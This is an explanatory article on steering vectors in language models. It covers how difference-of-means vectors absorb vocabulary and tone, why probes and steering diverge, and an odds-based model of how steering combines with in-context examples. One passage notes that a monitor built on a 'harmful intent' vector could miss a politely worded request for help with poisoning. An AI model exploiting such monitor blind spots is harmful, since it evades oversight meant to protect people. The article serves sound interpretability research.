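# What steering vectors encode: concept directions versus contextual inference in language models

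## What a steering vector is, and what it could encode

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it is running to change what it writes. Steering requires no retraining and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model behaves as before once researchers stop adding the vector. Researchers have made steering vectors for refusal, flattery, honesty, fear and many other things, and they usually name a vector after what they hoped it would capture.

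A steering vector's name is a hypothesis about what it encodes, and it can be wrong. A "guilt" vector comes from comparing texts that involve guilt with texts that do not, and the two sets also tend to differ in vocabulary, tone and sometimes layout. The vector may reflect what the model has inferred about the people in the text, or only the wording and tone that usually accompany guilt. A monitor built on a "harmful intent" vector that in fact tracks alarming vocabulary will flag crime fiction and miss a politely worded request for help with poisoning someone.

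### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It processes the tokens through a series of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that researchers steer. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, called the activation, which each layer revises. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019 used in early steering experiments, has 1,600 numbers per token, and more recent models have several thousand.

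Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network (the "MLP") then transforms whatever has gathered at each token. Neither part overwrites the activation; each adds its output to it, and this running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, and leaving out some rescaling:

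hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream after the attention output is added but before the MLP output is. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can add a vector of our own, and later layers will process it just as they process the outputs of earlier layers.

The token position at which activations are recorded also matters. In the sentence "The nurse learned that the chart was wrong, then gave the dose," the activation at "nurse" can't contain information about what the nurse did next, because attention carries information only forward. Anything the model infers about the nurse's conduct must be in the activations at the end of the sentence or later. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording activations at the last token, which is the common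 practice.

### Building a vector and adding it

The usual recipe starts from a contrast set: two groups of examples, one with the property and one without. Researchers run the model on all of them, record the activation at one chosen layer, average within each group, and subtract one average from the other. This is the difference of means:

v = mean(h | guilt) − mean(h | no guilt)

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at that layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The multiplier α is the dose. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the guilt stories averaged (5, 2) while the other stories averaged (3, 2). The vector would then be (2, 0), and a dose of 1.5 would turn an activation of (3, 7) into (6, 7). A negative dose shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

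The usual justification for expecting such a crude method to work is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that adding the direction strengthens the concept and projecting an activation onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts are best represented this way; in the weak version, some are. Barez and colleagues treat the success of steering as part of the evidence for the weak version and cite a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one.

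The idea behind steering vectors dates back at least to 2013, when researchers found that arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. By 2016 others could add smiles to generated faces by moving along a direction inside an image model. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, but each new vector required its own search by gradient descent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for this search. Its method, activation addition, subtracts the model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love" and adds the result to the model's activations as it processes another prompt. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Later that year, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named a broader programme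 of reading concepts from activations and controlling them, and applied it to honesty, emotion and power-seeking, among other things. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs, to reduce noise. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters. Contrastive activation addition is the difference-of-means recipe given above, and much of the later work uses it or something close to it.

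Large doses degrade the text a model writes. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models that were writing summaries. Doses beyond about 2 in either direction made the models invent facts that suited the target property, and still higher doses reduced the text to repeated words associated with that property. The figure of 2 does not apply to other experiments, because a dose's effect depends on the vector's length and the size of the activations at that layer.

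### Instruments

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. It is typically a weighted sum w·h, where w is the weights and h is the activations. For example, researchers could fit the weights on a thousand stories labelled "guilty" or "innocent", then use the sum to give a new story a guilt score.

Researchers usually measure how well such scores separate two classes with the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for their best probes of truthfulness and sentiment.

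Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activation at each token of a model's reply, and found positive values on "I cannot help" and negative values on "hack into your friend's Instagram account".

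Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what information they carry. For example, one could copy the activation at the full stop after "The nurse learned that the chart was wrong, then gave the dose" into a run on a story where the nurse learned of the error only after giving the dose, and see whether the model's answer to "Is the nurse to blame?" changes from no to yes.

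### Three things a "guilt" vector might encode

The least interesting possibility is that a steering vector encodes only vocabulary. Stories about guilt contain "stole", "confessed" and "sorry" more often than other stories do, and a guilt vector might encode only this difference. It would then respond to a dictionary entry for "remorse" but not to the sentence about the nurse, which has none of this vocabulary. Adding it would make words about crime and apology more likely. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector fits this description quite well. They tested it partly by counting words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" in the output, and the tokens that gained most in probability were mainly wedding words. That is fine for a vector meant to change the topic, but the same result for a guilt vector would not show whether it encoded anything about guilt beyond the vocabulary.

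The vector might instead encode some other feature of its contrast set. Guilt stories may be slower and sadder than the stories on the other side, more often in the first person, or longer. Panickssery and colleagues used prompts that end in "A" or "B", so the activations always separate by letter, whatever behaviour the question is about. If every refusing answer had been labelled A, the difference of means would have included the full difference between the letters. They therefore checked whether the activations also grouped by behaviour, and found that they began to about a third of the way through the layers.

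Vocabulary, tone and format are surface cues, which a model can detect without working out whether anybody is guilty. The remaining candidate is an inferred property, something true of the situation that the text does not state. The nurse sentence contains no word for wrongdoing. A reader infers guilt by noticing that the nurse already knew about the chart when giving the dose. The hypothesis is that the model does something equivalent and that the vector encodes the result.

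A matched pair can separate these candidates, at least in principle. Set "The nurse learned that the chart was wrong, then gave the dose" beside "The nurse gave the dose, then learned that the chart was wrong." The two sentences contain exactly the same words, in the same tone and at the same length. A bag-of-words baseline, which is a classifier that sees only which words occur, can do no better than guess between them. Only the order of events differs, and with it the nurse's guilt. If the same neutral sentence follows both, so that the last token is the same as well, a vector that scores the two differently is at least responding to something other than vocabulary. (It might still be responding to word order, which is why one such pair would settle very little.)

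A single vector can encode several of these things at once, because activations add. It can contain some vocabulary, some tone and some inferred guilt, and contrast sets tend to supply such mixtures. The useful question is usually how much of each a given vector contains and which part produces the steering effect.

### Guilt as a feeling and guilt as culpability

"Guilt" is also an ambiguous word. Day's (2014) encyclopedia entry *Guilt* distinguishes the emotion, a negative feeling about a wrongdoing, from the legal meaning, a person's culpability for an offence. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. *Beyond Self-Blame*, a study of parents whose child had died, describes several who felt guilty about things unrelated to responsibility for the death, such as celebrating a birthday or going out to dinner. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and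 Functionalist Perspective* describes the same pattern in people who have survived a war or a rape. The Seven Pillars Institute illustrates the converse, culpability without any feeling of guilt, with a financier who was convicted of fraud but maintains her innocence.

The two senses need different tests. Culpability depends on facts about the act. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories of blame, in which people weigh whether someone caused the harm, what they knew and intended, how much control they had, and whether they had a justification or an excuse. Someone can cause a harm without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being to blame. A test of whether a vector tracks culpability therefore has to vary these facts while keeping the emotional colouring constant. The nurse pair varies knowledge. Another pair could vary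 control (the pharmacy had mislabelled the vial) or add an excuse (a senior doctor had ordered the dose over the nurse's objection).

A test for the feeling keeps the act fixed and varies how the person takes it: the nurse did nothing wrong but still cannot eat that evening, or knowingly gave the dose and slept well. Without such cases, a high score for "guilt" is ambiguous, because people who feel guilty in ordinary stories have mostly done something wrong. This ambiguity presumably affects existing vectors too. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies vectors made by researchers at Anthropic, who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations as it processed them. This method is meant to capture the feeling, but a vector for an emotion like guilt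 is likely to encode a good deal of culpability as well.

### Reading a property and driving behaviour

Saying that a vector "encodes guilt" can mean either of two things. It can mean that activations score higher along the vector's direction when guilt is present, so the direction can be used to detect guilt. It can also mean that adding the vector changes the model's output by way of guilt, much as evidence of guilt in the prompt would. Zou and colleagues distinguished these claims and listed four kinds of experiment that bear on them. Correlation experiments test whether activity along the direction predicts the property, so they support only the first claim. Manipulation experiments strengthen or suppress that activity and observe the behaviour. Termination experiments remove it to test whether the behaviour needs it, and recovery experiments restore it after complete removal to test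 whether it is sufficient.

Information that can be read from a model's activations does not necessarily affect its output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials the model had got wrong, about 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same in image models that count objects. In the last layer, the count was easy to read from the parts of the activations that represent the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the model's answer. A probe can also be accurate because it exploits the format of the task, as highly accurate probes did in earlier work cited by *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

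Another, more mathematical reason applies even when the model does use the information. In the earlier example of activations with two numbers, the first might rise with both guilt and story length, and the second with length only. If guilty and innocent stories are equally long on average, the difference of means points along the first number alone. The best probe instead subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the variation due to length. This makes it an excellent detector but an odd steering vector, since adding it lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with guilt.

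Under standard assumptions, the direction that best separates two classes is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ describes how the numbers vary together among texts of the same class. This direction can point well away from Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions along the path between the two, using the formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, whose direction approaches that of Δμ as λ grows. They compared the directions in three models, at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes lay towards the Σ⁻¹Δμ end and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, but for sentiment it steered about as well, though a direction further along the path did better than either.

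Changing a model's activations can affect a property of its output even when probes cannot easily read that property from them. In the same image models, patching the object parts of the middle layers changed the count that the model gave, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts. They may have been passing on intermediate signals rather than the count itself. Successful steering also does not show that a vector worked through the property it is labelled with. Barez and colleagues point out that an added vector can affect several features at once, or produce the desired output by a route that the model does not normally use. They accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the behaviour. The label does not always reliably predict even the direction of the effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*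 (2025) cites work in which steering was counterproductive.

Suppose a guilt vector only raises the probability of "sorry", "ashamed" and "forgive". The steered model will write contrite paragraphs, and a judge will rate them high for guilt, even though the model didn't use a representation of anyone's guilt to write them. To support the stronger claim that the vector affects such a representation, we would want to see it change answers that depend on guilt but share none of its vocabulary, such as whether a nurse should keep the job or how many years a court should impose. There is no particular reason to expect a vector that only promotes apologetic words to change those answers.

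## Theory: what a contrast between examples puts into a vector

A guilt vector computed as a difference of means can encode apologetic words as well as guilt, because the subtraction captures every attribute on which the two groups of examples differ on average, in proportion to the size of the difference. This follows from a few lines of algebra if activations are roughly sums of attribute directions.

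### The difference of means, term by term

Suppose that each attribute k of a text, such as the culpability of its main character or the presence of crime words, has its own direction dₖ in activation space. The activation on text x is then

h(x) = h₀ + a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + noise

Here h₀ is the part common to all texts, and aₖ(x) is the amount of attribute k in this one. (This is the linear representation hypothesis written as a sum, and it fails wherever the hypothesis does.) Now average over the guilt stories, average over the others, and subtract. The common part cancels, the noise averages out, and each direction keeps a coefficient:

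v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …

Δₖ is the average amount of attribute k in the guilt stories minus its average amount in the others. The subtraction removes any attribute whose average is the same in both groups, however prominent it is in the texts, and keeps any attribute whose average differs, even if no one meant to vary it.

Suppose three attributes are each either present (1) or absent (0), and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

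| Attribute | Guilt stories | Other stories | Difference | Share of squared length | Share once crime words are balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable main character | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 46% | 72% |
| Crime words | 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 36% | 0% |
| Remorseful tone | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 18% | 28% |

The "guilt" vector is 0.8 of the culpability direction plus 0.7 of the crime-word direction plus 0.5 of the remorse direction. Its squared length is 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.25 = 1.38, and culpability accounts for only 46% of that (0.64).

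A story's score along the vector is the sum of the coefficients for the attributes it has. An innocent person in a remorseful story full of crime words scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, while a culprit described in plain words scores 0.8, so a monitor using this vector would rank the innocent person as more culpable. If we rewrite the stories so that crime words are equally common in both groups, their coefficient falls to zero and the culpability share rises to 72%. The culprit then scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5, but a remorseful tone still counts as evidence of guilt. Steering uses the same coefficients, so a dose of 1 of the original vector adds 0.7 of crime vocabulary along with 0.8 of culpability.

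Collecting more stories of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces the noise but doesn't change the Δs. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how quickly vectors stabilize as the sample grows. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. A vector this stable can still consist largely of cues.

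Real attribute directions are probably not at right angles, which adds another source of error. If the culpability and crime-word directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3, even a vector of pure culpability would give every story with crime words an extra 0.3. Balancing the examples controls which attributes go into a vector, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between their directions.

### When a cue does get in

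The algebra shows that a cue can enter a vector, but experiments are needed to determine whether it did and whether it affects the output. A cue's presence in the vector depends on whether the model represents it at the chosen layer and token, and its effect on the output depends on how later layers respond.

The most direct experiment is to plant a cue in the data and look for it in the vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. They made each vector by subtracting the average of all the class means from the concept's own mean, which is similar to the usual method. With the skewed data, the vectors had a cosine similarity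 of 0.849 with the topic direction, which puts about 72% of their squared length along it. Their steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2 that also rewards fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the planted topic had caused the drop.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) describe a cue that nobody planted. They gave a small Llama model logic problems in which a conclusion either followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model always answered that the conclusion followed, so it was right that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, but wrong that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average on successes, hoping for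 a vector that would repair the reasoning. But success and failure coincided almost perfectly with the two answer labels, so the labels were part of the contrast.

Adding the vector only on the kinds of problem the model had been failing raised accuracy there to 100%. On problems the model already solved, however, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model called valid conclusions contradictions. The vector was pushing the model toward one answer label, which would have looked like a complete success if only the failing problems had been tested.

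### Remedies and what they assume

If every guilt story is paired with one that differs only in guilt, subtraction cancels whatever the two share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends contrasting alternatives for the same input, where a dataset has them, to reduce differences in content. Shuffling the partners would leave the vector unchanged, because the average of the pair differences equals the difference of the group averages, so writing matched pairs helps only by making the two groups match in everything except guilt.

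Matching also leaves in place anything that changes along with the property in every pair. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses text pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Only the last word differs, so this contrast alone can't separate the emotion from the word for it. The paper also uses pairs of images, which don't contain the word. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where an age vector made from prompts that contrast a young woman with an old man also changed gender.

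To cross the property with its cues, the researcher writes equal numbers of stories for every combination of culprit or innocent person, crime words or none, and remorseful or neutral tone. The coefficients for crime words and remorse are then zero by design. Some of the eight combinations are hard to write, such as an innocent person full of remorse in a story about a robbery, and ordinary stories rarely include them.

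Crossing protects only against cues that somebody thought to list. It also assumes that the attributes' directions add. Suppose the model has one direction for culpability, one for crime words, and a third that is present only when the text describes a culprit in crime words. Half the culprits in a crossed set have this combination and none of the innocents do, so half of the third direction stays in the vector even though both attributes are perfectly balanced.

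Something like this may explain an early result on answer formats. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, randomising whether "A" or "B" (or "Yes" or "No") marked the answer that showed the intended behaviour. They measured how fast the model's preference for that answer grew with steering strength. Despite the randomisation, steering worked better when that answer had a particular letter or word, which differed between datasets. On some datasets, this bias accounted for much of the variation in steering's effect between examples. On several, the vector reduced the model's preference for the intended answer in nearly half the examples.

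Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors encoded spurious factors. But if attributes simply added, balancing the answer letters across examples would have removed the letter from the vector. Some bias remained, which suggests that the attributes interacted, either inside the vector or when later layers combined it with the prompt.

**Projecting out a nuisance direction.** If u is a unit vector along the cue, then v − (v·u)u is v with the cue removed. Xenos and colleagues repaired their skewed vectors this way. The method works if u is known and represents only the cue. In practice, u must also be estimated from a contrast between examples, which has the same difficulties.

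Suppose we estimate the crime-word direction by comparing the stories in the table that have crime words with those that don't. The stories with crime words include far more culprits. If the attributes occur independently within each group, the estimated direction has 0.57 parts culpability and 0.35 parts remorse for every 1 part crime words. Projecting it out cuts the culpability coefficient from 0.8 to 0.28 and turns the crime-word coefficient negative, at −0.22. Culpability then makes up about 50% of what is left, hardly more than before. A safer estimate would use only stories about innocent people, some with crime words and some without.

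Two methods try to work without an explicit list of cues. Xenos and colleagues keep only the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than examples of other concepts do. In the planted-topic test, this lowered the cosine similarity with the topic direction to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, without any topic labels. The method relies on the nuisance also appearing in examples of the other concepts. If guilt were the only concept whose examples contained crime words, the method would keep the direction for those words as part of guilt.

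*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to keep the features that differ most between the two groups and discard the rest as noise. With the best of four settings for how many features to keep, the success rate of difference-of-means vectors rose by 10 percentage points on sycophancy and 8 on coordination with other AIs, but fell by 2 on refusal. This method may well remove random variation, but it can't remove a cue that differs between the groups, because it selects features for that difference. It would easily keep features for the crime words in the table.

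Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference between positive and negative examples is the constant shift that minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative example and its positive partner. Across seven behaviours, the mean difference also steered a Llama 2 model better than the alternatives they tested. For refusal, accuracy was 90% with the mean difference, 80% with a classifier's weights and 64% with a principal component.

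But the shift is optimal for the dataset, including its cues. In the table's example, the positive stories contain more crime words, so deleting the crime-word part of the vector would bring it closer to the guilt direction but raise the average squared error by 0.49.

Logistic regression finds the direction that best predicts which group a text belongs to. It can separate correlated attributes to some extent, but it still gives weight to any cue that improves the prediction. If the attributes in the table occur independently within each group and there is no noise, its weights are 4.4 for culpability, 3.6 for crime words and 2.6 for remorse. The culpability share rises only from 46% to 50%, and the innocent person in the remorseful crime story still outscores the plainly described culprit, by 6.2 to 4.4.

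The choice of method often makes little difference to the direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic and mean-difference directions for compassion in two models. For honesty they were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower figure in the model whose honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate. Logistic regression can tilt away from the property, as the probe that cancelled story length did and as *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out for truth, so its direction isn't necessarily the closer one when the two differ.

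A principal component is the direction of greatest variation, so using one as a steering vector works only if the target property is what varies most. Im and Li found that for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the activations varied mostly along a direction almost perpendicular to the one they wanted. The method doesn't avoid confounds either. When Yuan and Vlachos rebuilt their vector from a principal component, accuracy on the problems the model already solved still fell, to 44.2%.

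### How much the examples matter

The geometry of a contrast set's examples predicts whether the set gives a reliable vector. Braun steered a Llama 2 chat model on 36 multiple-choice datasets and compared each pair's activation difference with the average difference. Where the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples in the wrong direction. On the least steerable datasets, the differences largely cancelled, so a typical pair difference was more than four times as long as the resulting vector, compared with about twice as long on the most steerable datasets. Steering also worked better where the two groups separated cleanly along the vector. These are correlations across datasets, but they make sense because one fixed shift can't suit pairs that need different shifts.

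A cue that appears in every pair can make the pairs agree just as well as the property can, so agreement does not show that the vector encodes the property. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the prompts, varying whether they ended with an answer, opened with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or included five worked examples. Prompts with instructions gave much more consistent differences, so ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but the resulting vectors steered no better. The differences were probably more consistent because every pair contained the same contrast between instructions.

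The seven kinds of prompt also produced quite different vectors from the same questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which reports part of the same work, gives cosine similarities between them from 0.07 to 0.86. But the vectors had similar average effects, and each moved about a third of the examples the wrong way. The additive model allows for this, because the vectors can share a component that affects the answer and differ in what they pick up from their prompt formats. Another possibility is that they produce the same answers through different mechanisms.

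*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general reason why similar effects are weak evidence about what vectors encode. Later layers are insensitive to many directions, so adding these directions to a vector doesn't noticeably change the output. The paper compared mean-difference vectors with principal components for five traits in two models. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The mathematical argument holds for small steering strengths, but the experiment supports it less than it appears to, because two vectors that both did very little would also have had similar effects.

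Sometimes a researcher wants the vector to encode a particular word. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates building vectors that steer a model from one word to a related one, and "guilt" is among its 15 targets. Each prompt gives the model a list of clues and asks it to guess the word. For the step from "shame" to "guilt", both lists contain "wrongdoing" and "regret", but the list for "guilt" adds "offense" and "confess", while the list for "shame" adds "exposed" and "blush". The vector is the average difference between the activations at the end of the two kinds of prompt.

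Wang and colleagues warn that contrast sets that differ in length, syntax or format may encode those artefacts, so they filter their lists, discarding pairs that reveal the word, differ in length by more than two tokens, fail a check by another language model, are near-duplicates, or are too hard to tell apart from the model's activations. About a quarter of the candidates survive. The last test, for separability, ensures that the model distinguishes the two lists but doesn't show how it does so.

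The vectors worked well for their purpose. A language-model judge scored how much the guilt vector strengthened the target word in sentences that already called for it. The vector scored 1.31 out of 2, against 0.45 for a baseline made by subtracting the input embeddings of the two words (the model's initial numerical representations of them). The guilt vector scored only 0.24 on unrelated sentences. So it contains more than the identity of the word "guilt". It may still contain the vocabulary of the clues, since "confess" and "blush" alone could distinguish the two lists.

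One of their examples shows how little such a vector can have to do with culpability. Given a sentence about a woman who feels something sudden and public after a crowd has laughed, the unsteered model wrote "shame". The steered model wrote that she felt guilt over what she had done, although the sentence doesn't mention her doing anything. This output is a success for a vector aimed at a word, but it would be an error for one that was supposed to track guilt in the situation.

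The comparison word also affects the vector. "Wrongdoing" is central to guilt, but it appears in both lists, so its contribution tends to cancel, leaving guilt as opposed to shame. Vectors that led to "guilt" from different starting words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with one another.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues made a refusal vector from the same kind of clue lists. On harmful requests, it raised the judge's score from 0.46 to 1.66, while a vector made from multiple-choice questions about refusing raised it to 1.36. The clue-list vector also caused less refusal of harmless requests. They call these results preliminary. Still, lists of associated words were enough to change the model's behaviour, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence that a vector came from examples of that behaviour.

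## Theory: how an added vector combines with what the model infers from the prompt

When someone adds a guilt vector while a model processes the story of the nurse and the chart, both the vector and the story affect whether the model treats the nurse as guilty. The contrast set determines what the vector contains, but the effect of adding it depends on how the later layers combine it with what the model infers from the story.

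Bigelow and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple rule for how steering combines with what the model infers from the prompt. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in a hidden concept, such as a psychopathic persona it might answer in, where "belief" means only the probability that the model's answers imply. Examples in the prompt change this belief as evidence would, and steering adds a fixed amount on top.

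### Odds, evidence and dose

The odds of a concept are the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Under Bayes's rule, evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the concept applies than if it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

To bring in steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume the linear representation hypothesis, in a form that lets a logistic classifier read the belief from an activation h. The log odds are then a constant plus a multiple of d·h, where d is the concept's direction. Steering replaces h with h + αd, which raises d·h by α times the squared length of d, whatever h was. The log odds therefore rise by the same amount per unit of dose on every prompt. With examples included, the formula is

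log odds = b + aα + γNᵖ

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, a is the rise in log odds per unit of dose α, and N is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept. The constants γ and p set how quickly evidence grows with the number of examples, and p is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before.

Suppose that a certain dose triples the odds, which means adding log 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds.

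| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 3 to 3 | 50% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 297 to 1 | 99.7% |

The vector adds the same amount to the log odds in every row, but belief rises by 25 percentage points in one row and by less than 1 in another. If the formula holds, a guilt vector should change belief most in a story that leaves open whether the nurse had seen the chart, and change it little when the story makes the answer obvious. Shifts in log odds are therefore a fairer comparison than changes in probability, which could suggest that the vector captured the concept in some contexts and missed it in others.

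Examples in the prompt can also increase the effect of a dose that seems to do little on its own. With a starting belief of 1%, γ = 1, p = 0.5 and 12 fitting examples, belief rises to 24% without steering and to 49% with the dose that triples the odds. With no examples, the same dose raises belief to only 3%. Steering also reduces the number of examples needed to pass 50% from 22 to 13.

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the model's prior belief, because the shift doesn't depend on the prompt. But the formula adds b and aα, so a changed prior has the same effect as a fixed amount of extra evidence. Under either description, the vector provides no information specific to the story, so a guilt vector of this kind would make the model more likely to find anyone guilty.

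### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions from five datasets about personas, including narcissism, psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each prompt began with up to 128 example questions, answered as the persona would answer them. They made the vectors by contrastive activation addition and ran the models at different combinations of dose and number of examples, averaging over 100 random prompts for each number of examples. For each model and dataset, they fitted the formula's four constants to 725 of these averages, then tested it on doses left out of the fit.

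The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was also 0.98 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for belief to pass 50% at a given dose, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. It was somewhat less accurate for openness, a trait the models already tended to show, with a correlation of 0.87.

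The formula works only within a limited range of doses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the range was about −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. At much larger doses, the answers drifted towards 50:50, even after many examples. One possible reason is that a large dose turns activations from quite different prompts to nearly the same direction, which would make it hard to recover what the model had inferred from the prompt. The post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports that probes could read four concepts just as well after every activation was rescaled to the same length, while length alone revealed almost nothing, so the information was in the direction. If an activation has length 10 and the added vector has length 1 and is at right angles to it, a dose of 5 turns the activation by 27 degrees and a dose of 40 turns it by 76.

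Even within the working range, a good fit doesn't show that the vector acts on an inferred persona. Bigelow and colleagues equate belief in the persona with the probability of the answer that matches it. On a yes-or-no question, anything that raises one answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to the steering strength will produce the same S-shaped curve.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived such a curve for a simplified model whose concepts are just sets of tokens, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. A difference-of-means vector multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), and the model then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log probability after contexts of the target group minus its average after the others. As α increases, the total probability of the target group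 rises along an S-curve, even though the model has no persona or situation to infer. The curve that Bigelow and colleagues found is therefore compatible both with belief updating and with a vector that directly makes certain words more likely.

Fitting averages also hides what happens on individual prompts. Under the formula, a positive dose cannot lower the odds when a is positive, yet Tan and colleagues found datasets where steering reduced the preference for the intended answer in nearly half the examples. If a dose raises the log odds by 2 on three quarters of prompts and lowers them by 2 on the rest, the average shift is 1, which is consistent with a positive a. Besides spurious cues and poorly separated groups, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) mentions a third proposed explanation for these reversals, which is that a concept's geometry may differ between contexts.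 That would directly contradict the formula, because a would then vary with the prompt.

### A vector taken from examples does only part of their work

If examples and steering act on the same belief, a vector taken from examples might replace them. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tested this using a choice between two sentence structures. English allows both "gave the child the ball" and "gave the ball to the child", and a verb's bias is how strongly it favors one structure over the other. After reading sentences with one structure, people and language models become more likely to use it, an effect called structural priming.

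Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B a series of sentences that used one verb in one of two structures, and recorded the activation at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged ten such activations to make a vector, then added it at the verb of a new sentence that had no examples before it. They didn't subtract a second group of activations, so the vector could include anything the ten series had in common. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, vectors from "to" sentences raised the model's preference for "to" with all 22 verbs tested, and vectors from the other structure lowered it. At layer 10, both kinds of vector often moved the preference in the same direction.

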